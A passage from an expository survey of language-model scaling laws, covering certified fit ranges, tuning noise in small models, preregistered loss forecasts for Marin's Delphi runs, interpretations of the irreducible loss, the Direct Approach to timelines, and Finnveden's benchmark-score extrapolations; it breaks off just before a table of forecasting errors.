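This makes it easy to put a limit on how well any curve in a region can fit. Suppose a region contains every curve with E between 1.5 and 1.6 and R₁ between 0.8 and 0.9, while the smallest run has a loss of 2.7. These curves predict a loss of at most 2.5 for that run, so they all miss it by at least 0.2 nats. The algorithm works out this minimum error for every run and combines the penalties into a lower bound on the fitting error anywhere in the region. If the bound is higher than the error of the best fit found so far, the algorithm discards the region.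 Otherwise it cuts the region in half and repeats the test on each half. It stops once no remaining region could improve on the best fit by more than a chosen tolerance.

A second search finds the range of losses that near-optimal fits predict for a larger model. The algorithm ranks the regions by the highest loss their curves predict at the target compute, and discards regions that cannot contain a near-optimal fit. It keeps splitting the top-ranked region until the top-ranked region contains only near-optimal fits, and takes that region's highest prediction as the upper end of the range. The same search in reverse finds the lower end. On the synthetic ladder, the fits within 1% of the optimum predict losses from 0.12 to 0.24 at 3 × 10²³ FLOPs. Each end took under a minute to compute.

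In the worst case, the computing time grows exponentially with the number of coefficients. For the five-coefficient Chinchilla formula, the researchers could certify a best fit but could not certify a range of predictions to a tight enough tolerance. The factors of 14 to 146 therefore come from an ordinary local search, which may have missed more extreme curves, so the true ranges are at least as wide.

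Even a certified range holds only for the chosen formula and the particular losses in the ladder. If the Skaling law describes the runs better than the Chinchilla formula does, the true loss can fall outside the range. Repeating the ladder with new random seeds would also give slightly different losses and a different range.

### Tuning and noise in very small models

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Nicholas Lourie and his co-workers at Meta and New York University examined how the fit depends on the runs used for it. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the laws on models with up to 268 million. For each size, they randomly sampled hyperparameters (settings that a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate) and kept the best run.

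With 4 hyperparameter settings per model size, no scaling law was visible. With 16, the results were still too noisy to estimate one. With 64, a law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256. Few developers search this thoroughly, which may explain why other researchers had found scaling laws unreliable for models this small.

Small models need more tuning because fewer settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the sampled settings gave a loss within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A developer who tries four random settings therefore has a 28% chance of coming that close with the smaller model and a 73% chance with the larger one. If every size gets the same amount of tuning, the smallest models end up furthest above their best loss. The fitted curve is then too steep, because some of the improvement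 at larger sizes comes from easier tuning rather than from scale.

More tuning reduces this error at a rate that depends on γ, the effective number of hyperparameters, which counts only the directions in which changing the settings affects the loss much. With M random settings, the expected gap to the best loss shrinks roughly as M^(−2/γ). Halving the gap therefore takes four times as many runs if γ is 4, but only about 1.4 times as many if γ is 1. The researchers found that γ fell to about 1 as their models grew.

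Other choices mattered less than the number of settings. Tuning separately for each combination of parameters and tokens halved the squared error on the test models, and lowering the learning rate towards the end of training reduced it by 98%, but a recognizable law was present even without these refinements. Including embeddings in the parameter count made little difference.

The estimate of E was imprecise even with good tuning. The researchers repeated the fit with independent samples, each containing 128 runs at 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. The fitted curves agreed closely near the data but diverged farther from it, and their values of E varied widely. *Small-Scale Experiments* explains that, in general, every fitted law approaches its own E at a large enough scale, and E is hard to estimate until the loss has begun to level off.

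Whether two designs share one E or each have their own can reverse a comparison between them. The researchers compared transformers that normalize their internal values before each block of computation (pre-norm) with transformers that do so afterwards (post-norm). With a separate E for each design, the extrapolated loss of post-norm models fell below that of pre-norm models at a scale beyond any the researchers had trained, but with a shared E, pre-norm stayed ahead. Extrapolation alone could not settle which design was better. The researchers preferred pre-norm because it did better at the sizes they had trained and was easier to tune.

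### Forecasts registered before the result

Developers have nevertheless forecast the loss of much larger models with good results. The best-known early case is GPT-4, which OpenAI announced in March 2023. OpenAI fitted a power law in compute, plus a constant, to the losses of smaller models and used it to forecast GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which was kept out of the training data. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using any of that run's results. OpenAI reported that the forecast was highly accurate and published a chart of it, but not the fitted coefficients. Outsiders learned of the forecast only after it had succeeded, so they could not tell whether OpenAI had made others that failed.

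A preregistered forecast removes this doubt, because the forecaster records it before the result is known. In 2026, Marin Community preregistered a forecast of the final loss of Delphi's largest model, which has 25 billion parameters and was trained with 10²³ FLOPs. The forecast came within 0.2% of the actual loss, using a scaling law fitted to models trained with at most 1/300 as much compute.

Delphi's recipe left few settings to choose separately for the small runs and the large one. Marin used fixed rules to set each model's size, number of training tokens and learning rate from the compute budget. One rule multiplies the learning rate by (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion. For the largest run, with 628 billion tokens, this factor reduces the learning rate to 19% of its reference value. The optimizer also held the size of each weight matrix constant,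 which made weight decay, another setting that developers normally tune, unnecessary. All the runs used the same mixture of web pages, code and mathematical text.

The project then tried a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, announced a forecast of 2.252 nats for a model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active for each token. According to a summary published with the announcement, the run's loss was lower than forecast. That is good for the developers, but it is still a forecasting error, and its size matters as much as if the loss had been higher than forecast.

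A larger mixture-of-experts run, with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, is a harder test. *Meta Models* (Li and Liu, 2026) compared the run's loss at 14 checkpoints, the last of them 14.61% of the way through training, with Marin's official scaling law, which the project had fitted to four smaller runs. The law's predictions were off by 0.058 nats on average, or about 2.6% of the loss at the last checkpoint. Losses partway through a run depend on the learning-rate schedule as well as on scale, so these results do not show how accurate the forecast of the final loss will be.

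Li and Liu did better by including measurements from early in the large run. They used TabPFN, a pretrained model that fills in missing values in a table from examples. Given the four smaller runs and five measurements from the first 3.84% of the large one, its error was 0.022 nats on the same checkpoints. Without those five measurements, its error was 0.079 nats, worse than the official law's. A developer can therefore use this method to correct the forecast after starting a run, but not to decide whether to start it.

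### Comparing forecasts on the Delphi ladder

Delphi is one of the four ladders on which Mlodozeniec and Frei found such wide ranges, yet the forecast made from it was very accurate. Li and Liu help to reconcile these results by comparing several predictors on the same held-out models. They fitted each new predictor to the 81 smaller runs, which used up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, and tested it on three runs at 10²¹ FLOPs, three at 10²² and the single run at 10²³. The table gives the average error in nats over these seven runs.

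| Predictor | Average error |
|---|---|
| TabPFN, correcting a Chinchilla fit | 0.009 |
| Marin's own earlier forecast | 0.018 |
| TabPFN alone | 0.053 |
| Chinchilla fit | 0.149 |

The Chinchilla fit's error of 0.149 nats was eight times that of Marin's forecast, and nearly as large as the whole reducible loss that Epoch AI's coefficients give for Chinchilla, 0.157 nats. The accuracy of a forecast therefore depended on the choice of formula and fitting method as well as on the small runs, as one would expect from the wide ranges.

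Marin's average error of 0.018 nats is 0.6% to 0.9% of a loss between 2 and 3 nats. That is several times the 0.2% error that Marin reported for its largest run, which is its best-known result. The two figures may not be for exactly the same text, but a forecaster planning a similar ladder should probably expect the larger error.

TabPFN's average error was lower, but Li and Liu made these predictions after the runs had finished, while Marin committed to its forecast beforehand. The error also grew as the predictions extrapolated further, from 0.005 nats at 10²¹ FLOPs and 0.006 at 10²² to 0.032 at 10²³. Six of the seven runs used no more than about 33 times the compute of the largest of the small runs, so the average mostly reflects shorter extrapolations.

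This would have been hard to foresee from tests within the ladder. When Li and Liu left out one compute budget at a time from the 81 small runs and predicted its losses from the other runs, the average error was 0.0044 nats, but the error on the largest run was seven times as high. Testing on omitted small runs mostly measures how well the fit interpolates, even when the forecaster intends to extrapolate 300-fold.

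### Accurate total loss with an uncertain split

The two sets of results are also closer than they seem, because one compares amounts of compute and the other compares losses, and even a large increase in compute lowers the loss by only a few percent. With Epoch AI's coefficients, a model like Chinchilla has a total loss of 1.97 nats, and its reducible loss falls as C^(−0.178). Using 14 times the compute would lower the total loss by 0.06 nats, or 3%, and using 146 times the compute would lower it by 0.09 nats, or 5%.

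On the same curve, lowering the loss by 0.2% takes about 15% more compute. Lowering it by 0.018 nats takes about twice the compute, so Marin's average error in loss is equivalent to about a factor of two in compute.

As with the two sets of Chinchilla coefficients, errors in the irreducible and reducible parts of the loss largely cancel in the total. In the invented example, the three laws predict losses of 1.81, 1.83 and 1.84 nats at 10²³ FLOPs, ten times the compute of the largest run in the ladder. These totals are within 1% of the middle value, but their reducible parts are 0.16, 0.13 and 0.09 nats, and the highest is 75% above the lowest.

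A forecaster may do well by choosing the irreducible loss, E, in advance. For the 535-billion-parameter run, Marin fixed E at 1.5 nats and fitted only the amplitude and exponent of a power law in compute. This prevents the fit from giving E an implausible value when there are only four runs to fit. The law only has to match the total loss over the range of the forecast, so a good forecast would be weak evidence that the irreducible loss is 1.5 nats.

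The cancellation weakens as compute grows, because the reducible loss shrinks and the error in the total approaches the error in E. In the example, the gap between the highest and lowest forecasts widens from 0.03 nats at 10²³ FLOPs to 0.065 at 3 × 10²⁴, and would eventually reach 0.10. Delphi's result supports extrapolating about 300-fold in compute under its recipe, but it is little evidence for extrapolating a million-fold.

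### What has to stay the same

This kind of forecast assumes that the large run follows the same recipe as the small ones, including the rule for dividing compute between parameters and tokens. Marin designed Delphi for the lowest loss at a given compute budget. Many developers instead overtrain, training a smaller model on more tokens so that it costs less to run. An overtrained model has a higher loss than a curve fitted to compute-optimal runs predicts, so a forecaster has to add the difference to the predicted loss.

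The hyperparameters also have to be about equally good at every size. Marin's hyperparameter sweep, which Li and Liu reanalysed, contains 3,737 runs across 24 combinations of model width, batch size and number of tokens, with at least 150 trials for all but one combination. That minimum is between the 64 settings at which *Small-Scale Experiments* found an imprecise law and the 256 at which the law became accurate, although Marin's models were larger and probably easier to tune.

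Changing the training data can shift the loss even when size and compute stay the same. Li and Liu tested this on DataDecide, a collection of models trained on 25 data recipes. They used TabPFN to predict the loss of models with 750 million to 1 billion parameters from smaller ones. The average error was 0.018 nats when TabPFN knew which recipe each model had used and 0.112 when it did not. Among models of the same size, the recipe accounted for 99% of the variation in loss. TabPFN had examples of every recipe at smaller sizes, so the lower error applies only to recipes that a developer has already tried on small models.

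## What the irreducible loss measures

A forecast of total loss can be accurate even when the estimate of the irreducible loss, E, is wrong. But a forecaster who wants to know how far a model is from perfect prediction needs the reducible loss, which is the total loss minus E. The answer therefore depends on whether E is a property of the text or of the models in the fit.

### Two readings of E

On the entropy reading, E is the uncertainty about the next token that remains after the best possible use of the preceding text. On the model-limit reading, E is only the loss that one family of models approaches, given its tokenizer, training data and context length (how much preceding text a model can read). This loss can include some divergence that another family could remove.

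If a developer changes the architecture but tests on the same text, the reducible loss may shrink faster or slower. E stays the same on the entropy reading but can change on the model-limit reading.

The effect of data cleaning on E depends on whether the developer cleans the test text or the training text. Deleting serial numbers from the test text lowers its entropy because they are hard to predict, while deleting repeated legal notices raises it because they are easy to predict. If the developer cleans only the training text, E on the unchanged test text stays the same under the entropy reading. Under the model-limit reading, E can rise, because a model that has never seen a legal notice may predict one badly at any scale.

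Lengthening the context does little to show which of the two readings is correct, because E can fall under both. Knowing more of the preceding text can't increase the average uncertainty about the next token. Under the entropy reading, E should also level off at the entropy rate, the uncertainty that remains with unlimited preceding text, and this value should be the same for every architecture.

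These predictions are hard to test because few ladders determine E precisely enough. For example, *Small-Scale Experiments* could not settle whether pre-norm and post-norm transformers share one E. Some theorists define E as the entropy of the data. Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026) do this in *Effective Frontiers* and derive power laws only for the rest of the loss, which they attribute to rare patterns that the model has not yet learned.

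Sparse autoencoders clearly show that the constant in a loss fit need not be a true limit. They reconstruct a language model's internal values using only a few active units at a time. Their fits needed a constant even though perfect reconstruction is possible. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the constant fell as k^(−0.085), where k is the number of active units, so quadrupling k lowered it by 11%.

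The researchers suggest that the internal values may contain unstructured noise, which autoencoders get better at reconstructing only very slowly as they grow. Such noise would bend the loss curve away from a power law and look like a floor. The same could happen with text, because the fitted irreducible term will include any part of the loss that falls too slowly to notice across the ladder.

### Estimates in bits per byte

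Values of E in nats per token are not comparable across tokenizers, because a longer token carries more of the text's uncertainty. Hoffmann and colleagues' E of 1.69 nats per token is 0.61 bits per byte if their tokens average 4 bytes, and 0.49 if they average 5.

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of English by having a person guess a passage letter by letter and recording how many guesses each letter took. Someone who would make the same guesses could recover the passage from these counts alone, so the entropy of the counts is an upper limit on the entropy of the text. Shannon also derived a lower limit, which strictly holds only for an ideal guesser. With 100 letters of context, the limits were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. His alphabet had 26 letters and a space, so these figures are only roughly comparable to bits per byte of ordinary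 text.

Released models now give tighter upper limits on the entropy of text, because a model's expected loss on text it has not memorized cannot be lower than the entropy. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measured several large models and extrapolated to an irreducible loss. It used educational web pages from FineWeb-Edu, with 512 bytes of context, and web pages collected in August 2026, with up to 1,024 tokens of context.

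| | FineWeb-Edu, 512 bytes | Recent web pages, up to 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolated E | 0.593 | 0.458 |
| Kimi-K2-Base | 0.638 | 0.491 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | 0.682 | 0.481 |

All values are in bits per byte. On FineWeb-Edu, the loss of the best model, Kimi-K2-Base, is within 0.045 bits of the extrapolated limit, and both values are near the bottom of Shannon's range. On the recent pages, both models' losses are well below that range. This doesn't contradict Shannon's estimate, because the models have much more than 100 letters of context, and web pages differ from the book his subject was guessing.

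The two columns also show that E has no single value for "English". Kimi-K2-Base's loss differs by 0.147 bits between the columns, and the extrapolated E differs by 0.135 bits. Both the text and the context length changed, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

The estimate for recent pages comes from 28 sets of models in five families. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues gave each family its own power laws but fitted one irreducible loss, E, for all of them. The fit therefore assumes that E is the entropy of the text and can't confirm it. Values of E from 0.375 to 0.508 bits per byte fitted acceptably, but they lowered the top of this range to 0.481 because DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had already reached that loss. That model's reducible loss is 0.024 bits per byte at the best-fitting E and 0.106 at the lowest acceptable E, more than four times as much.

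One of the study's comparisons used an earlier estimate of E for C4, a collection of web text, as the lower limit on loss. The estimate was 0.630 bits per byte, but two models had lower losses, GLM-4.5-Base at 0.602 and DeepSeek-V3-Base at 0.621. Either the estimate was too high to be the entropy, or these models had seen some of the text in training. C4 dates from 2019, so the second explanation is plausible, and the researchers used pages from August 2026 to make such overlap less likely.

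Part of the reducible loss can be measured without estimating E. If several models trained from different random seeds make different predictions, averaging the predictions lowers the loss, and the loss this removes can't have been entropy. For three Delphi models with 9.7 billion parameters, averaging lowered the loss on recent pages by 0.016 bits per byte. The models' average reducible loss is at least that large and probably far larger, because averaging doesn't remove errors that the models share. At the study's values of E, the 0.016 bits are only 6% to 10% of the reducible loss.

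### Entropy and context length

A theory from 2026 connects the reducible loss to measurable properties of text. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, consider a model with enough parameters and compute, so that only its training data limits it. They start from two observations about text:

Hₙ − H∞ ∝ n^(−γ)

correlation between tokens n positions apart ∝ n^(−β)

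Hₙ is the entropy of the next token given the previous n tokens, and the entropy rate H∞ is its limit as n grows. The difference Hₙ − H∞ shrinks as a power of n, and correlations between tokens shrink as a power of the distance between them.

A model can learn to use a token n positions back only if the training data reveals the correlation at that distance. In a sample of D tokens, random noise in a measured correlation is proportional to D^(−1/2). The correlation stands out from the noise as long as n^(−β) is larger than this, which gives the greatest usable distance:

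n* ∝ D^(1/(2β))

If the model quickly learns to make good use of everything within that distance, its loss is close to the entropy at n*. Substituting n* into the first formula gives:

L − H∞ ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

With invented values of β = 1 and γ = 0.325, ten times as much data lets the model use text about 3.2 times as far back and removes about 31% of the reducible loss.

The researchers tested the theory on TinyStories, a set of simple machine-written stories, and on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. Counting how often each long sequence occurs would take far too much text, so they estimated γ from the losses of trained models at each context length, getting 0.325 for TinyStories and 0.265 for WikiText. On TinyStories, γ was nearly the same for three transformer designs, which suggests that it is a property of the text. The predicted exponents matched the losses of models trained on different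 amounts of data, without any further fitting. Both datasets are small, and the theory may not apply to networks that are slower to use the context within reach, such as shallow ones.

The theory supports interpreting a fitted E as the entropy of text for a particular context window. A model that can read at most T tokens can't get its loss below the entropies for contexts up to T, however much data it trains on, so its E is above the entropy rate. If the power law continued at the measured values of γ, each doubling of context would remove 17% to 20% of the gap between H_T and H∞.

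The theory predicts how fast the loss approaches its limit, the entropy rate H∞, but not the value of that limit. When Cagnetta and colleagues rescaled the loss curves for different context lengths using a formula that doesn't include H∞, the curves fell onto a single curve. Their data therefore does little to determine the entropy rate.

### From reducible loss to a judge's verdict

Most forecasters convert loss into a benchmark score. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, proposed a method without a benchmark, which Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach. It treats the reducible loss as the divergence between a model's text and human text, and uses it to calculate how much text a judge would need to tell them apart. They argue that if the judge can't do so over the length of a scientific paper, the model must be about as competent as the people who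 write such papers. The compute needed to train this model is then an upper bound on what that level of ability requires.

Imagine an ideal judge who knows the exact probabilities that both the model and human writers give to every token. The judge starts with even odds and updates them after each token, stopping at 90% confidence, when the odds are 9 to 1 either way. The evidence needed is ln 9, or 2.20 nats. The judge reaches the right verdict 90% of the time and the wrong one 10% of the time, so the average evidence for the truth is (0.9 − 0.1) × 2.20 = 1.76 nats. When the text is human, each token adds the divergence on average, so:

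tokens needed ≈ 1.76 / reducible loss

For text from the model, the average evidence per token is the divergence in the opposite direction, which the loss does not measure. The two divergences are nearly equal when the distributions are close. Tokens also depend on one another. Barnett and Besiroglu handle this by treating language as a process whose statistics stay constant over a long text, which they acknowledge is a simplification.

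Human judges notice less than an ideal judge, and Barnett and Besiroglu assume that they gather evidence more slowly by a constant factor. Epoch AI polled its staff and got a median of 53 for this factor, which put the length over which a model would have to pass as human between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens. A typical scientific paper has about 5,600 tokens.

For a length of 20,000 tokens and a slowdown of 50, both near the middle of these estimates, an ideal judge would need 20,000 / 50 = 400 tokens, so the reducible loss has to be 1.76 / 400 = 0.0044 nats per token. With Epoch AI's coefficients, Chinchilla's reducible loss is 0.157 nats per token, which an ideal judge would detect after about 11 tokens and a human judge after about 560.

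The last step is to find the compute that gives a reducible loss of 0.0044 nats. With the printed Chinchilla coefficients, the best allocation splits it into 0.00198 for parameters and 0.00241 for training tokens, so:

N = (406.4 / 0.00198)^(1/0.34) ≈ 4.2 × 10¹⁵

D = (410.7 / 0.00241)^(1/0.28) ≈ 4.8 × 10¹⁸

C = 6ND ≈ 1.2 × 10³⁵ FLOPs

This is about 200 billion times Chinchilla's compute. With Epoch AI's refitted coefficients, the same calculation gives 3.0 × 10³² FLOPs, about 400 times less. The Direct Approach uses only the reducible part of the loss, so its estimate is exposed to errors that would cancel in the total loss.

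Epoch AI treated the inputs as probability distributions and combined the result with projections of spending, hardware and algorithms to forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that would change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Because the method gives an upper bound, Epoch AI also moved its compute estimates towards 10²⁵ FLOPs, keeping five sevenths of the distance in orders of magnitude, so a requirement of 10³⁵ FLOPs becomes about 10³². By March 2024, the model gave a median date of 2029 and a 57% probability of it arriving by 2030. Epoch AI warned that these outputs were not its authors' overall views.

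The dates depend heavily on the guesses behind them. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* varied the inputs to an earlier version of the calculation, whose median date was 2033. Requiring the model to pass as human for ten times as much text moved the median to 2057, and assuming that judges are only two to five times slower than ideal moved it to 2076. In a separate version, replacing the original Chinchilla coefficients with the refitted ones lowered the median compute from 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ FLOPs and moved the median date from 2054 to 2044.

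### Objections to the Direct Approach

The method works only if the fitted E almost exactly equals the true entropy. Suppose the true entropy is 0.03 nats per token below E, a gap equal to one standard error in Epoch AI's refit. Even a model with unlimited parameters and data would then diverge from the true distribution by 0.03 nats per token. An ideal judge would detect this after about 59 tokens, and a human judge with a slowdown of 50 after about 2,900. No amount of compute would get this family of models to 20,000 tokens, so the calculated figure would not be an upper bound.

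Barnett has replied that a broad enough family of models, trained on enough data, should approach the entropy, although he expects limited context windows to prevent real models from quite reaching it. He regards the Chinchilla law as the best data available at the time and thinks better measurements could replace it. This is a reasonable defence of the framework, but its numerical estimates are still unreliable, because the required reducible loss is about a seventh of the standard error in E.

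Another objection is that imitation differs from competence. A program can play Go superbly without playing like a human. Barnett and Besiroglu agree, and they call their result an upper bound because passing as an expert is sufficient for competence but not necessary. The method compares the model's text with what people write, so it doesn't require the model to match people at guessing the next token, which people do poorly.

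Passing as human may not be enough. An important new paper goes beyond earlier ones, so a model could reproduce typical papers without being able to make a discovery. Barnett accepts this but says he is trying to measure how hard it is to train a model that reasons reliably over long texts, and that models already produce some work unlike anything in their training data. The test also depends heavily on the judge, who might not notice that a convincing paper reports an experiment nobody ran. Barnett and Besiroglu allow the judge tools and unlimited time, which makes the test stricter but the slowdown factor harder to guess.

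The choice of text also matters. The Chinchilla law describes average loss on a broad mixture of text, but Epoch AI applies it to scientific writing. A model's average loss could keep falling because it gets better at predicting shopping pages, even if its ability to do research barely changes. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that the coefficients apply only to the models and data in the original study.

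Barnett and Besiroglu had not tested the method when they published it, but they proposed ways to do so. Volunteers could read a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model wrote it. This would measure the slowdown factor and show whether it is constant across different kinds of text. Researchers could also apply the method to chess and Go and compare its bounds with the compute that successful programs used. Barnett and Besiroglu also suggested studying how loss relates to benchmark results.

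## Predicting benchmark scores from loss on general text

Barnett and Besiroglu interpreted a predicted loss without using a benchmark. Most forecasters instead convert the loss to a benchmark score with a curve fitted to existing models. Their choice of curve partly determines how much the score depends on the irreducible loss, E.

### Finnveden's forecasts from GPT-3

When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, it published benchmark scores for eight models of different sizes. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Lukas Finnveden (2020) used these scores to forecast how well larger models would do.

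Finnveden plotted the scores against loss on held-out text rather than model size, because a curve against size would have understated the benefit of scale. All eight models trained on 300 billion tokens, far more than is efficient for the smallest ones, so the small models were unusually good for their size. Using loss relies on the usual assumption that models with equal losses have similar scores. Finnveden expected exceptions on single benchmarks to average out.

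The benchmarks fell into 11 categories, such as translation, reading comprehension and arithmetic. Finnveden normalized the scores so that chance was 0 and the maximum, which had to be guessed, was 1. Where OpenAI had reported human performance, Finnveden set the maximum about 5% above it. For translation, Finnveden assumed that the highest possible score was 55 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

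Scores in most categories improved at similar rates and followed roughly straight lines against the logarithm of the loss. Finnveden named three exceptions. In arithmetic and word unscrambling, scores hardly changed among the smaller models and then rose very quickly. Finnveden thought these tasks were so narrow that a model could do them reliably once it had learned the method. The third exception was ANLI, in which a model judges whether a statement is consistent with a passage. People wrote its questions to fool earlier models, and only the largest GPT-3 model had begun to score above chance.

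Finnveden extended the trends with both straight lines and S-curves, because it is hard to tell from noisy data where an S-curve will bend until many points lie past the bend. The S-curves ran from 0% to 100%, with their midpoint at 50%. Finnveden thought the lines would probably be too optimistic above 90% and the S-curves somewhat too pessimistic. Finnveden did not extend the lines for the three exceptions or the S-curve for ANLI.

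Finnveden converted loss to compute using Kaplan and colleagues' formula based on parameters and tokens, because their simpler law for compute was bound to fail at larger scale. Finnveden forecast that scores close to the maximum would require at least 1,000 times more compute, which would cost around $1 billion in 2020 prices, and thought that 100,000 to a million times more would more likely than not be enough.

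### Checks against PaLM, PaLM-2 and GPT-4

In April 2022, Google published results for PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters trained on 780 billion tokens. Finnveden added them to the graph in *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022). Google had not reported a comparable loss, so Finnveden inferred one from the numbers of parameters and tokens. The check therefore tested the predicted loss and the score curve together, and an error in the first could have hidden an error in the second.

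Finnveden repeated the exercise in 2023 with PaLM-2 and GPT-4. The table shows how PaLM and GPT-4 compared with the S-curves.

| Model | Above the forecast | On the forecast | Below the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | SuperGLUE (a set of language-understanding tests) | Common sense, reading comprehension | Completing passages, resolving pronouns, factual questions |
| GPT-4 | ARC-Challenge (school science) | HellaSwag (everyday events) | WinoGrande (resolving pronouns), DROP (reading and arithmetic) |

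Both models' average scores matched the forecast. Finnveden did not give PaLM's average much weight, because it counted every category equally and a different weighting would have changed it. Google had also had two years since GPT-3 to improve its training methods, so a model that only matched the trend may have performed worse than it should have for its compute.

For the 2023 update, Finnveden changed the horizontal axis to the reducible loss given by the published Chinchilla formula (0.23 nats for PaLM). For each GPT-3 model, Finnveden used Kaplan's formula to find the parameters and tokens needed to reach the model's measured loss, then entered those into the Chinchilla formula. Entering the actual parameters and tokens would have given the small models too low a loss, because OpenAI had probably not tuned them to make good use of 300 billion tokens. The two methods differed in equivalent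 compute by a factor of about four for the smallest models and 1.6 for GPT-3 itself. The new axis also moved the forecasts earlier, even before Finnveden added any new models, because Chinchilla's allocation reaches a given loss with less compute.

The check against PaLM-2 relied on a leaked report of 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion tokens, which implies 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs of training compute. Finnveden considered anything from 3.9 × 10²⁴ to 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs plausible. The average score was about equally consistent with both ends of this range, which differ by a factor of 3.6, so the check was not very demanding.

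Finnveden assumed that GPT-4 was trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, Epoch AI's estimate, and treated it as equivalent to a model that split this compute between parameters and data as Chinchilla's formula recommends. OpenAI had reported scores on only four of the more than 20 benchmarks in the original forecast. Models were already close to the maximum score on these four, where an S-curve is nearly flat, so many different forecasts would look right. Finnveden had expected better training methods and fine-tuning to put GPT-4 above the trend, and therefore found the result slightly disappointing.

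GPT-4's assumed compute is about 60 times GPT-3's, so the average followed the trend across a large increase in compute. The forecasts for separate categories and benchmarks were less accurate: only three of the ten entries in the table matched the forecast.

### How a score forecast depends on E

Finnveden argued that the steadiest trend should connect the reducible loss with the remaining error, the distance between a score and its maximum. If s is the normalized score, a straight line between the logarithms of these two quantities means:

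1 − s = k × (L − E)^m

As scores approach the maximum, an S-curve drawn against the logarithm of the reducible loss takes the same form. Because the forecaster subtracts the irreducible loss, E, before taking the logarithm, changing E stretches some parts of the horizontal axis more than others. This changes the fitted slope m and the predicted score at any loss outside the range of the data.

Suppose two models from the earlier invented ladder, with losses of 2.70 and 1.95 nats, have remaining errors of 80% and 40%. A forecaster wants to predict the score at a loss of 1.80 nats. Both 1.65 and 1.75 were plausible values of E for this ladder.

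If E is 1.65, the reducible loss falls from 1.05 to 0.30 between the two models while the error halves, so m = ln 2 / ln 3.5 = 0.55. At a loss of 1.80, the reducible loss halves to 0.15, and the error is 0.40 × 2^−0.55, or 27%. If E is 1.75, m is 0.44. The reducible loss then falls by a factor of four, from 0.20 to 0.05, and the error is 0.40 × 4^−0.44, or 22%. With the same data from the two known models, the forecast score is therefore 73% or 78%, depending on E.

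A curve written in total loss avoids this. Suppose the forecaster instead draws a straight line between the logarithm of the error and the total loss:

1 − s = k × e^(γL)

Substituting L = E + R, where R is the reducible loss, turns the right-hand side into (k × e^(γE)) × e^(γR). A different E changes only the constant in front, which the fit adjusts anyway. Similarly, an S-curve in total loss accounts for a shift in E by moving its midpoint. The table compares the two kinds of curve, including their forecasts for a compute budget of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs.

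| Forecast score | E = 1.65 | E = 1.75 |
|---|---|---|
| At a loss of 1.80, line in log reducible loss | 73% | 78% |
| At a loss of 1.80, line in total loss | 65% | 65% |
| At 3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, line in log reducible loss | 83% | 83% |
| At 3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, line in total loss | 68% | 66% |

The dependence on E disappears in the third row because the forecaster used the same two models for both steps. The reducible loss is a power law in compute and the error is a power law in the reducible loss, so the error is a power law in compute, and the two models alone determine its exponent. A larger E raises the large model's predicted loss, but it also raises the score that the score curve gives for that loss, and the two changes cancel.

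This cancellation fails if the forecaster takes the score curve from other models or uses a different value of E in each step. It also fails if someone measures a new model's loss and uses it to predict the score. If the score curve is a function of total loss, an error in E affects the forecast only through the predicted loss, and changes it by two points in this example.

The shape of the curve affects the forecast much more than E does. Both lines fit the two known models exactly, but their forecasts for 3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs are at least 15 points apart.

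Finnveden's 2023 axis depends less visibly on the Chinchilla fit. The formula for reducible loss doesn't contain E, but Hoffmann and colleagues estimated its coefficients together with E. With Epoch AI's refitted coefficients, PaLM's reducible loss is 0.13 nats instead of 0.23. The other models' reducible losses also change, so the score forecasts change by less than this difference suggests.

### An exponential curve for average error

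OpenAI and Google trained the models in Finnveden's graphs for other purposes, with different data and methods. For *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues trained 104 models to test such forecasts. Each model had between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on C4, RedPajama or RefinedWeb, which are collections of web text and other documents. The number of training tokens per parameter, M, ranged from 5 to 640.

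For the loss, they used the Chinchilla formula with equal exponents for parameters and tokens. Since C = 6ND and M = D/N, the number of parameters is √(C/6M) and the number of tokens is √(CM/6). Substituting these gives:

L = E + (a × M^η + b × M^(−η)) × C^(−η)

where η is half the original exponent. Overtraining raises the reducible loss at a given level of compute but does not change how fast it falls as compute grows.

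They fitted this formula to five runs with at most 411 million parameters. On RedPajama, it predicted the loss of two much larger runs to within 0.7%, using 300 times less compute. One was a 1.4-billion-parameter model overtrained on 900 billion tokens, and the other was a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 138 billion.

For the second step, they used an exponential curve in total loss:

average error = ε − k × e^(−γL)

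The error here is the share of wrong answers, without normalization. A simple case shows where such a curve could come from. If a model must produce an answer of ℓ tokens and gets each one right with probability e^(−L), it gets the whole answer right with probability e^(−ℓL). Its error is then 1 − e^(−ℓL), which is the formula with ε = k = 1 and γ = ℓ. Gadre and colleagues fitted all three constants freely and got values of γ between 0.71 and 0.76, so their curve is an empirical fit in which γ is not a number of tokens.

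They averaged the error over 17 tasks. The table gives the forecasting errors for the 6.9-billion-parameter models, as percentages of the actual error rate.

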